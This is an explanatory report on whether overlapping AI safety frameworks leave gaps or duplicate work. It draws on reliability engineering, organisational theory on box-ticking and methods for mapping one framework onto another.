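# Does the growing number of AI safety frameworks leave gaps or duplicate work?

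## What the frameworks are and what would count as a gap or a redundancy

An AI safety framework is a document that tells an organisation how to manage the risks of artificial intelligence. In this broad sense, a framework can be a law, a technical standard, a government guide or a company's own policy. Frameworks work mostly through controls, which are specific safeguards or procedures, such as reviewing who has access to a system. Large AI developers now have to follow several frameworks at once, and so do many businesses that only use AI.

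People disagree about whether the growing number of frameworks makes anyone safer. A new framework may deal with a risk that the earlier ones missed, or it may require the same paperwork in a new format. *Global AI Governance* (2025), a law firm's article in The AI Journal, remarks that the main standards overlap so much that it is hard to work out what each is for. Research on AI frameworks is only a few years old, so much of the useful evidence comes from computer security and financial reporting, where organisations have dealt with overlapping rules for about two decades.

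### Five kinds of AI framework

Risk catalogues list what can go wrong. Researchers write most of them, and they are not binding. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes one such catalogue, the AI Risk Repository, as a database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks (*What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*).

Guidance adds advice on what to do about the risks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). It is voluntary and open to any organisation.

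A certifiable standard is one that an outside auditor can check an organisation against. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which experts from national standards bodies wrote through two international organisations, ISO and IEC. *International Standards on AI*, a guide from OIML, the international body for legal metrology, lists its main components as a risk management framework and a policy for responsible use. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so a certificate covers how an organisation runs a process, not whether its product is safe. Companies adopt it by choice or because a customer insists.

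AI developers also make their own commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Signatories promise to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Each company writes its own policy and can change it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. Another METR page, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and four other signatories that had not published one.

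Binding laws are the newest kind of framework. The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for AI models on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and applies most of its duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

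These kinds of framework overlap. The AI Act left so much detail open that the European Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply. Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on technology policy, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers. Companies must obey the Act but can choose whether to sign the Code. A signatory has to write its own safety framework, so one legal duty can reach a company's staff through three documents.

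### Why the number grew

There is no agreed count of AI safety frameworks. The United Nations agency ITU runs the *AI Standards Exchange Database*, which gives access to more than 870 AI standards and related technical publications, including unfinished ones. The AI Standards Hub's *Standards Database* covers more than 500. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, reports that the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI alone had 44 published standards and 48 in development in July 2026. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has classified more than 1,000 laws and other governance documents, mostly American.

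The number of frameworks is growing partly because different bodies see different problems to address. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is based on the argument that AI has security risks that ordinary software doesn't, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from. The government also intended the code to contribute to a global standard, so its plan always involved a second document.

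Dissatisfaction with existing frameworks leads to new ones. In SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers had already adopted voluntary frameworks but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, so it made frameworks mandatory. Smaller authorities also act when a central one does not. US states passed fewer than 10 AI-related bills in 2020 and 150 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), while Congress passed no comprehensive law. The report cautions that the number of bills doesn't measure their significance, since one major law can outweigh dozens of narrow ones.

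### The older regimes

The main comparison is with five regimes from finance and security. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law, requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a private standard written by a council that the card brands founded. Businesses that handle card data must follow it under their contracts.

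ISO/IEC 27001 is a management-system standard for information security, the counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, and organisations can be certified to it. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework, first published in 2014, is guidance that is voluntary for most organisations. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on the controls at a service provider, such as a cloud company, and customers often want to see one before they sign a contract. A payments company that rents out software and lists its shares in New York could easily have to deal with all five.

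### Gaps, duplication and the rest

An argument about frameworks can go wrong because two people mean different things by "gap" or "redundancy." The table defines each term and lists the evidence that would show that a gap or redundancy exists.

| Term | Meaning | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | A risk, system or organisation that no applicable framework addresses with a usable requirement | A close reading of every applicable text against a list of risks; better still, an incident that no requirement reached |
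| Duplication | Two frameworks asking for the same work or evidence with no added protection | Records of staff time and evidence requests, plus signs that dropping one set would let nothing extra through |
| Useful redundancy | Overlap in which one safeguard catches what another misses | Records of real or planted faults that show which safeguard caught each one |
| Conflict | Two requirements that no single setting, deadline or definition can meet | The two clauses side by side, or a company that broke one rule to obey the other |
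| Box-ticking | Meeting the letter of a requirement without reducing the risk behind it; organisation scholars call this decoupling | Tests of whether the control works, or rates of harm with and without it |

All five can apply to one small part of a company's work. For example, a hypothetical developer that sells a frontier model in Europe and California wants to protect the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, because anyone who copies them has the model.

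The developer has three frameworks to follow. The first is the EU Code, whose security rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under these rules, the developer must authorise only the people and software that need access to unreleased weights, enforce this with multi-factor login, and check the authorisations at least every six months. The second is SB 53, which requires the developer to publish a description of how it secures unreleased weights and then follow it. The third is the developer's own frontier safety framework. Suppose this framework borrows a clause that METR quotes from a 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. The clause describes plans for sample audits of whether controls work and for independent attack tests by outside experts.

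Suppose a company's security team carries out one access review and writes it up for the EU's AI Office, for the public website under California's rules, and for the company's board. Most of this is probably duplication, but the public version, with secrets removed, informs outsiders who don't see the unredacted report sent to the AI Office. It would clearly be wasteful to review the same access list twice in a month because two sets of paperwork need different dates.

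Suppose the reviewers work from a list of employees and overlook an old account that belongs to software. The outside testers find it and break in. This redundancy is useful, and it comes from the company's own policy, because the Code calls for independent outside validation only where in-house expertise is inadequate. If the testers had looked only at accounts on the employee list, they would have missed it too, and the second check would not have helped.

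Real conflicts are hard to find in these texts. The law firm BCLP gives the EU deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach as five days, and SB 53 allows fifteen days for a critical safety incident, but a company that reports to both authorities within five days meets both deadlines. The access rules are more likely to conflict. The Code requires adequate access for independent evaluators, including, where appropriate, access to the model's internal activations and gradients. If the developer's own policy barred everyone outside a core research team from accessing the weights by any route, outside evaluators could not examine those internals, and the developer could not comply with both documents.

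A gap could arise if the company sells a second model only in the United States and a thief copies its weights but has so far hurt nobody. The EU rules do not apply to this model. Under SB 53, according to ETO AGORA's copy of the law, theft of weights is in itself a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If the company's own policy does not promise to notify anyone, none of the three frameworks requires it to tell any authority about the theft.

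A company can meet a requirement without reducing the risk, even if nobody acts in bad faith. For example, a busy manager might simply approve all 400 names on the six-monthly list. Vague wording makes this easier. NVIDIA's policy, in METR's collection, promises "rigorous security protocols" around the weights, and it is hard to imagine what would count as breaking that promise. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve company policies, found more generally that vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether a company has kept them.

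This example had three frameworks throughout, so a count of documents cannot establish any of the five. Counting the documents that mention a topic is only slightly better, because it ignores differences in detail. Eleven of the twelve policies METR compared include security for model weights. Amazon's entry describes encryption methods and hardware login tokens, while NVIDIA's is a single sentence, but both count equally toward the eleven.

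We can't tell much from similarity between documents either. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, concluded in *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* that all the frameworks it analysed follow a similar and sometimes functionally equivalent process. We would expect to see this whether the frameworks duplicated each other or backed each other up. On its *Crosswalk Documents* page, NIST lists crosswalks, which are tables that match the requirements of one framework to those of another, but it warns that a listing does not imply that either text comprehensively covers the other.

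### Where the comparison with security and finance may break

AI safety frameworks change more often than the older regimes. ISO/IEC 27001 has had three editions since 2005. Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. A study of AI frameworks can therefore be out of date by the time people read it, which is seldom a problem for studies of Sarbanes-Oxley.

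The frameworks' boundaries also move. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. In their statement accompanying the European Commission's text, they warned that the AI Act's computing threshold might soon stop singling out the most advanced models, because estimates put hundreds of models above it within a few years. California's law provides for a yearly review of its definitions. Mohsen Seifi, a vice president at the standards body ASTM International (2026), made the broader complaint that AI is advancing faster than the standards infrastructure needed to use it safely.

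Measurement is probably the bigger difficulty. Researchers can count stolen card records and corrected accounts, imperfectly, across thousands of companies. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, too few for a statistical comparison of those under a rule and those outside it to show much. The catastrophes that frontier safety frameworks exist to prevent are also rare or have never happened, so their absence is weak evidence that a control works. The policies also don't always include a standard to measure against. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

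How much this matters depends on the control. Limiting who can copy model weights is much like limiting who can copy a payroll database, so the security evidence should carry over fairly well. But payment cards and company accounts offer no close equivalent to a test of whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

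## When overlapping rules act as backups and when they fail together

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that duplication, which managers usually treat as waste, can make an organisation more reliable. His article opens with an airliner that landed safely with a damaged rudder. The pilot said he had compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau argued that airliners perform reliably because they are full of redundancy, and he thought public offices were wrong to try to eliminate it.

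Landau took the mathematics from John von Neumann, who had proved that unreliable parts can form a system more reliable than any one of them. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes a passage in which Landau noted that a few backups can be enough, because reliability grows much faster than the number of spare parts. In the blog's own example, a process with 100 steps and no backups succeeds only 36.6% of the time, even though each step works 99% of the time.

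He also argued that an organisation with the fewest possible parts could not detect its own errors, according to another post that quotes him, Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). If only one office does a job, nobody has anything to compare its work with. In the 2022 post's example, the Pentagon was paying more than $400 million for a rocket launch and learned that one could cost less than $100 million only because SpaceX built a rival rocket.

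Suppose n checks test for the same problem and each misses it with probability q. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one check doesn't make a miss by another more or less likely, the chance that all of them miss the problem is q^n. With three checks that each miss one problem in five, this is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. Out of 1,000 problems, one check alone would miss 200 and the three together would miss 8.

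### Checks with the same blind spot

Whether overlapping rules act as backups or fail together depends heavily on how independent they are. *Redundancy Killers* (1998), an engineering paper on safety-critical systems, describes two ways backups can fail together. One part's failure can cause the other's, or an outside event can disable both.

Backups that work the same way can fail together. In July 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner broke apart over Iowa. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, each with its own pumps and fluid, and the engine's fragments disabled all three. The crew steered by varying the power of the other two engines, which did not rely on hydraulics, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

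Something similar could happen with AI frameworks. An auditor working under one framework might accept a certificate issued under another without testing anything, and so repeat any mistake made by the auditor who issued it. Or two auditors might both test carefully but start from the same incomplete list of accounts.

The formula needs one more term to allow for this. Let b be the fraction of each check's misses that come from a cause common to all the checks. The common cause defeats every check at once with probability bq. Each check's remaining misses, with probability (1 − b)q, are independent as before. The chance that every check misses the problem is then about

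bq + ((1 − b)q)^n

Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. With q = 0.2, n = 3 and b = 0.5, it gives 0.1 + 0.001 = 0.101, so the three checks miss about 101 problems in 1,000, instead of the 8 they would miss if they failed independently.

With b at 0.5, two checks have a combined miss rate of 0.11. A third lowers it by less than one percentage point, and no number of extra checks can bring it below 0.1. Making the checks less alike lowers it more. If b falls to 0.25, the rate for two checks is about 0.073, which is below the 0.1 limit.

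The value 0.5 is only an illustration, but b is unlikely to be close to zero for AI frameworks. Their drafters read each other's documents, and the OECD found that the frameworks it compared all follow a similar process. The same few employees also often supply the evidence for all the frameworks.

The same reasoning applies when authors choose which risks to write about. Suppose there are 24 kinds of AI risk and five documents that each cover eight, about as many as the median AI risk framework covers. If the authors choose at random, each document omits a given risk with probability 2/3, and all five omit it with probability (2/3)^5, or about 0.13. On average, about 3 of the 24 risks remain uncovered. If four of the authors copy the fifth, 16 remain uncovered. If the authors divided up the list, they could cover all 24 risks with three documents.

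Even when authors choose risks independently, about 13 of the 24 risks appear in two or more of the five documents and 3 appear in none. Complaints about repetition and about gaps can therefore both be right.

Authors who work independently can still leave large gaps if they have the same interests. Suppose 12 of the risks are well known and 12 are obscure, and each author independently picks 7 well-known risks and 1 obscure one. The five documents then leave about 8 risks uncovered, nearly all of them obscure. A sixth document by an author with the same interests would help very little.

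### How people respond to a second check

People, unlike machine parts, might work less hard when they know they have a backup. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan considered this danger in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) and warned that extra guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce.

Sagan described three ways that adding backups can make a system less safe. The first is a common-mode error, a single fault that disables everything. Each added part could cause one, since an extra aircraft engine might catch fire and an extra guard might secretly work for the attackers. The second is that guards may shirk because they expect a colleague to deal with any trouble. The third, which Sagan called overcompensation, is that people who feel well protected may take more risks.

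*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) built these mechanisms into a computer simulation. In an earlier version of the paper, the number of guards grew while the capacity to supervise them stayed fixed. Security improved at first but fell before it reached the target, because more infiltrators got in. Shirking made this worse. Overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire, but it left less margin for an infiltrator to overcome. The decline depends heavily on the fixed capacity for supervision, so a site that hired supervisors along with guards might not see one.

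*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) shows how much Sagan's conclusion about shirking depends on the assumed loss of effectiveness with each added guard. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead tried versions in which every guard keeps 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness with each addition. The table shows the resulting chance that at least one guard succeeds.

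| Number of guards | Each loses 15 points per addition | Each keeps 85% per addition | Each keeps 95% per addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a second guard helps but a sixth makes the force useless. Under the mildest assumption, extra guards do no noticeable harm until the force is far larger than the 15 guards on Bunn's chart. Bunn wrote that no public data showed which assumption was right and that reasoning from first principles could not settle it. He also wrote that guards might become more effective in larger numbers, because a bigger force can require two people to be present for any critical task and guards who expect to win are more likely to fight. He recommended collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear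 sites already ran.

Sagan's argument is therefore a good reason to measure the effect of an extra check, but it can't show that a sixth AI framework does harm.

Government agencies can also leave work to each other. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, modelled a political superior who decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies have their own policy preferences and choose their policies or how hard to work. Extra agencies can help the superior when their aims differ from the superior's. They help less if even one agency has aims similar to the superior's, and several agencies may then do worse than one because each relies on the others.

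A simpler model, the volunteer's dilemma, shows how a group can do worse than one member alone. Suppose that every agency benefits if somebody investigates a problem, and that investigating costs an agency a fifth of that benefit. A lone agency will always investigate. If several agencies face the same choice and cannot coordinate, each will sometimes hold back in the hope that another acts. In the equilibrium where all n agencies behave alike, the chance that nobody investigates is 0.2^(n/(n−1)), which is 4% with two agencies, 9% with three and 17% with ten. Each agency after the first therefore raises the chance of a miss, the opposite of the effect of adding checks in the reliability formula.

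The legal scholar William Buzbee (2003) applied a related idea to the writing of rules. When many regulators could act on a problem but none has primary responsibility, people who want action don't know whom to ask. They divide their demands among several offices, so no office faces strong demand. A regulator is unlikely to be blamed for doing nothing, and if it acts, the others may undo its work. Buzbee called this a regulatory commons, by analogy with a shared pasture that nobody looks after. He expected it where regulators' territories do not match the causes and effects of the harm. He thought that rules, some of them strict, might then arrive in bursts after a crisis.

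American states now pass many AI bills, so legislators are clearly not ignoring AI as a whole. Buzbee's argument would apply better to particular risks, such as a harm that starts with a developer in one country, passes through a software company in a second and injures people in a third.

### Compliance on paper

A company may comply with a rule without becoming safer, even if somebody checks its compliance. In the classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many offices and procedures because outsiders expect them, and that doing so brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the procedures help with the work. For example, a university gains prestige by hiring a Nobel Prize winner even if this does little for its teaching.

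Organisations run into difficulty when the expected procedures don't suit the work, or when different outsiders expect incompatible things. Enforcing every procedure strictly would mostly produce a public record of the organisation's own inconsistencies. According to Meyer and Rowan, organisations often let their formal structure and daily work diverge instead, by inspecting lightly, keeping their goals vague and trusting employees to act in good faith. This is called decoupling, or more plainly, box-ticking. Meyer and Rowan did not consider it fraud, since employees often cooperate informally to get the real work done.

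On this account, adding frameworks makes box-ticking worse mainly when the frameworks conflict with each other or with the work. Two frameworks that require the same sensible thing would not have this effect. How easily outsiders can judge the result also matters. Meyer and Rowan contrasted cars, which customers and governments can inspect, with high school graduates, whose education is harder to discredit. Protection against a rare AI catastrophe is probably more like education than like cars in this respect. Meyer and Rowan also expected organisations in one industry to look alike on paper while their practices varied widely, which is another reason not to infer much from the similarity of AI companies' policies.

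In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) later distinguished two kinds of decoupling: a gap between policy and practice, and a gap between means and ends. They argued that scholars had concentrated on the first, which was less important. A company has the first kind if its policy requires an access review and nobody does one. It has the second if staff carefully do the review every six months but work from a list that omits software accounts. Bromley and Powell thought the second kind had become more common as pressure for accountability grew. They expected it to make organisations more complicated internally, keep them in constant reform and divert resources from their main goals.

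An auditor can find the first problem by checking whether the review took place. An honest audit can miss the second, because everyone did what the policy required. *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, a paper on sustainability standards, associates this second problem especially with fields where people struggle to understand practices, causes and performance. People have the same difficulty in much of AI safety.

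Field studies confirm that organisations respond to similar demands in different ways. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly selected charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, 93 of which had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some charities adopted plans that had little effect on their work, while others planned routinely but didn't connect the planning closely to their mission. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies. They found that companies under identical pressures decoupled their practices from their stated policies in different ways and for different reasons, and that some did so unintentionally.

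These studies are good evidence that box-ticking happens and that bad faith isn't always the cause. But they can't show whether a tenth framework produces more box-ticking than the first, because Bromley and colleagues followed a single management practice, and Crilly and colleagues compared companies under the same pressures.

Economists have a different explanation for wasted compliance work, based on what an overseer can measure. In a model by Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks. The employer sees only imprecise signals of the worker's effort and chooses how much to pay for each signal. The best contract maximises

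B(t) − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα

t is the worker's effort on each task, B is the benefit of that effort, and C is its cost to the worker. The last term is the cost of making the worker's pay uncertain, which grows with the pay rates, α, the measurement errors, Σ, and the worker's dislike of risk, r. The employer has to accept that the worker will choose whichever efforts pay best.

If an employer pays more for one task, the worker shifts attention to it from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of paying teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The model partly supports them. The harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the weaker the case for rewarding the measurable one, and sometimes a fixed wage is best.

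AI frameworks often call for documents because outsiders can check them more easily than they can check whether a model is safe. Unless a company hires more people to comply with a new framework, its staff will probably spend less time on open-ended testing and more on writing. This prediction would not hold if the framework rewarded the testing itself.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also concluded that each task should be the responsibility of only one person. This contradicts Landau less than it seems to, because they were asking how to motivate effort. Their model leaves out the purpose of a backup, which is to have a second person catch the first one's mistakes.

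They also recommended putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. An AI company might follow this advice by giving the paperwork to a compliance team and the hard-to-measure safety research to somebody else. Yet Michael Power, a scholar of auditing whom Bromley and colleagues quote, regarded a special unit for handling audits as a sign of decoupling. An outsider couldn't tell from an organisation chart whether the company had divided the tasks sensibly or decoupled, because that would depend on whether the researchers had enough time and authority to do their work.

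Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, modelled an agency whose overseer can veto new regulations but can observe only some of the agency's effort. The agency puts too much effort into what the overseer can see and too little into the rest, but oversight can still improve the overall quality of its regulations. An AI safety framework could likewise cause a good deal of wasted paperwork and still be better than having no framework.

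### The case for several authorities

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career arguing against the assumption that the remedy for problems like these is a single authority with a single rulebook. She favoured polycentric systems, in which several authorities make decisions with some independence from one another. *Beyond Markets and States* (2010) describes research on police services in 80 American metropolitan areas, where reformers had assumed that having many small departments was wasteful. Ostrom and her colleagues found that two departments rarely provided the same service to the same residents. They also found that the most efficient departments produced more from the same resources in areas with many departments than in areas with few.

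Ostrom rarely found overlap among the police, which is evidence that having many authorities doesn't necessarily mean they duplicate work. But most police departments had their own territory, and residents could compare one with the next. A large AI developer may have to answer to several authorities for the same model, so overlap could be much more common in AI.

Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi addressed that situation more directly in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), arguing that American agencies often share responsibilities, that Congress is unlikely to merge them all, and that agencies can reduce the drawbacks by coordinating. Agencies can consult each other, sign agreements or write rules jointly, as the environmental and road safety agencies did for car emissions and fuel economy. An agreement to divide the work would solve the volunteer's dilemma, in which nobody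 investigates because the agencies can't settle who will go first. But agencies that share their methods and data may come to share their blind spots, which raises b in the reliability formula.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the history of environmental, trade and security agreements to assess international AI governance. They found that a central body could have more political power, avoid duplicated work and make it harder for countries or companies to shop around for the easiest forum. It could also be slow to set up and unable to adapt, a serious drawback in a field that changes quickly. They thought a well-designed central body could do good, but that committing to a bad one might be worse than fragmentation.

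Under the reliability formula, three checks that each miss 20% of problems, with half of those misses in common, together miss 10.1%. To match them, a single merged check could miss about 10%, half the rate of each old one. That seems possible if the merger frees experienced staff from repetitive work. But if the three checks were independent, the merged one could miss no more than 0.8%. The case for merging is therefore much stronger when the existing frameworks have the same blind spots.

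Merging rulebooks into one also leaves no other rulebook to cover a risk that the merged one omits. Enforcement may still vary, since bank supervisors have applied the same rulebook differently, but supervisors who enforce the same text are unlikely to look for something it omits.

### What each side predicts

The most direct test would be to plant faults and see which checks find them. Suppose researchers plant 1,000 faults for three checks that each miss a fifth of them. If the checks are independent, all three should miss about 8 of the same faults, and if half of the misses have a common cause, about 101. Each check finds 800 faults in both cases, so researchers need to record which faults each check missed, not just how many.

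Sagan's and Ting's arguments imply that adding a new check may make an existing one worse, whereas Landau's calculation assumes that the existing one stays the same. To test this, researchers could compare how often an auditor finds known faults before and after a company adopts a second framework, provided that the auditor knows about the second framework. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts a different decline, in work that none of the frameworks measures, such as open-ended testing.

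Another test is to compare the risks that each document lists. If authors choose topics independently, new documents should soon mention most of the risks that earlier ones left out. If authors copy each other or prefer the same popular topics, the same risks should stay missing even as more documents are published. Buzbee's theory predicts more specifically that the missing risks will be those that cross the boundaries between authorities.

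To detect box-ticking, researchers would have to look beyond the documents to companies' daily work and incidents. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that new policies will often leave daily work unchanged, especially where the rules conflict and outsiders can't judge the results. Bromley and Powell's theory predicts that many companies will follow their policies properly and still have about as many incidents as before. If the frameworks work as backups, incidents should become rarer or less severe as companies add them.

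Merging two regimes would test whether their overlap was duplication or useful redundancy. If it was duplication, companies should save staff time and have no more incidents than before. If it was useful redundancy, some problems that one of the old regimes used to catch should go undetected at every company that follows the merged rules.

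## How frameworks are mapped onto one another and where the mappings go wrong

To merge two frameworks, or to reuse work done for one under the other, people first have to find out which requirements match. Companies and standards bodies do this with crosswalks, which list the corresponding requirements. A crosswalk can save a lot of reading, but it can also make two requirements look interchangeable when they aren't.

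### How to make a crosswalk

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477; Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out a method for mapping security and privacy documents onto one another. It advises mappers to begin by writing down who will use the mapping and why, what kinds of text it compares, in which direction, and how complete it will be. A compliance team that wants to know what else a second standard requires needs a different table from an engineer who wants further reading.

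The mapper then splits each text into requirements small enough to compare, using judgement to decide how small. For example, NIST's main catalogue of security controls groups them into 20 families. Matching whole families is quick but not very informative, while matching every detail may take too long to be practical.

Next, the mapper compares the requirements in pairs and labels each pair. IR 8477 offers five labels taken from set theory. The requirements in this table are invented.

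| Requirement A | Requirement B | Relation of A to B | If a company meets A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every six months who can reach the model weights | Every six months, review all access to the model weights | Equal | It meets B |
| Log all sign-ins | Log failed sign-ins | Superset | It meets B |
| Log failed sign-ins | Log all sign-ins | Subset | It meets part of B |
| Review employees' access every six months | Review employees' and software accounts' access every year | Intersects | It meets part of B and does some work that B doesn't require |
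| Train staff to report incidents | Encrypt the model weights | None | It has made no progress on B |

The last step is to record the reason for each label, including whether the mapper compared the wording, the meaning or the practical result. For example, two NIST frameworks share a requirement about authorised entities, but one lists "devices, users, and processes" and the other "individuals, processes, and devices". A mapper who compares the wording would label the requirements as intersecting, while one who compares the meaning would label them as equal if "users" and "individuals" refer to the same people. Scarfone and colleagues also recommend asking other experts to review a sample of the mapping early, which reduces the effect of one person's bias.

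Many published crosswalks omit the labels and only indicate that two requirements are related. Readers then have to guess how.

Outside organisations made most of the AI crosswalks that NIST lists. Microsoft supplied the one for ISO/IEC 42001, for example, and the American standards body INCITS supplied several for other ISO standards. NIST staff check that a submission reflects NIST's own framework accurately, but the listing rules don't require the same accuracy for the other document.

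Crosswalks also go out of date. NIST's January 2023 comparison with the EU AI Act is based on the proposed law. Lawmakers later made several changes, including a new chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

### Why "intersects" does not mean "satisfies"

Suppose a company has reviewed its employees' access and now consults the fourth row of the crosswalk table, which correctly links the two requirements. If a manager takes the link as proof that the company has met requirement B, nobody will review the software accounts.

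Software can convert most of the five labels into statements about whether meeting one requirement helps to meet the other. Scarfone and colleagues make an exception for "intersects with" because it shows that two requirements overlap but not how, so an expert has to go back and read both.

Human oversight of AI is one example. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) compared the AI Act's detailed rules on how people must be able to intervene with ISO/IEC 42001's requirement for documented management of oversight, and found that neither fully covered the other. A company could have excellent oversight procedures for a system that nobody can stop, or could install a stop button without documenting how oversight is managed. Butt and colleagues therefore wrote combined controls that require both the ability to intervene and documented management.

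The set-theory labels also include none for conflicting requirements. If one rule requires a company to keep its logs for a year and another requires it to delete them after 30 days, a hurried mapper might well choose "intersects" because both rules concern log retention. IR 8477 has a separate set of labels that includes "contrary" for such cases. The US Government Accountability Office has found real examples, with federal agencies requiring conflicting settings for the same security controls.

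An empty row in a crosswalk may mean that the mapper found a weak link and left it out, since Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording only the strongest direct links in most cases. Crosswalks are fairly good for finding requirements that one framework has and the other lacks, but they omit any risk that neither framework addresses.

### Errors along a chain

Comparing 50 frameworks directly with one another would take 1,225 crosswalks, while mapping 49 of them to a single central framework takes only 49. People may therefore take the shortcut of assuming that two frameworks match because each has been mapped to the central one.

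Chaining two crosswalks can fail even if both are right. Suppose framework A requires a review of employees' access, B requires a review of both employees' and software accounts' access, and C requires a review of software accounts' access. B overlaps with both A and C, but A and C do not overlap with each other. A chain is safe if every link is "equal", or if every link is "superset" in the same direction. If a chain includes "intersects" or changes direction, readers cannot infer from the links how its two ends are related.

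Mistakes also compound when crosswalks are chained. If each link is right 80% of the time, mistakes are independent, and one wrong link spoils the chain, a chain of two links is right 64% of the time and a chain of three 51%. Scarfone and colleagues also warn against assuming that A supports B in the same way as B supports C, because the people who made the two crosswalks may have had different purposes.

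In *Your ATs to Ts*, Hamer, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tried chaining as one of four ways to match cyberattack techniques with tasks that protect software. One chain linked attackers' use of poorly protected credentials to automated security scanning through two NIST documents. The other three methods were asking a language model, going through a published list of defences, and reading reports on three major attacks. The four methods agreed slightly, scoring 0.1 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

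Mistakes probably explain only part of this low score, since the methods drew on very different evidence. But even when two methods agreed on a pair, people often did not accept it. In August 2026, Hamer and colleagues published an update in which two researchers examined 437 pairs suggested by both the attack reports and one other method. The update added only 79 of them.

### How far mappers agree

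People can agree well when they have clear definitions and a short list of pairs. The two researchers in the update disagreed on just 26 of the 437. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.85. Kappa is a score that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*RegDivergence-101* (2026) also reports a kappa of 0.85, for two people who compared 101 pairs of life-science rules from different jurisdictions. They agreed on 90% of the pairs, and the kappa implies that they would have agreed on about a third by chance. They almost always agreed on whether one side had no rule on the subject (0.98), but agreed less on whether two existing rules were consistent (about 0.8). Mappings of AI frameworks could have the same problem, because it is harder to judge whether two requirements intersect than whether one is missing.

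Both studies gave people a prepared list of pairs. Someone who makes a crosswalk from scratch also has to find the pairs, so agreement on the finished table could be much lower.

Automated mapping can appear more accurate than it is. *AppSec Core* (Farinha, 2026) maps 31 documents, ten of them about AI, onto a common model of software security. Earlier papers on the model reported that its automatic links agreed with outside references for 100% of items in one comparison and 97% in another. When Farinha shuffled the references at random, agreement was still 98% and 97%.

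The measure was far too easy to satisfy. It counted two items as agreeing if their links shared any one of ten broad subject areas, and each item's links covered about half of those areas. Two items that each cover five areas picked at random have only a 1 in 252 chance of sharing none.

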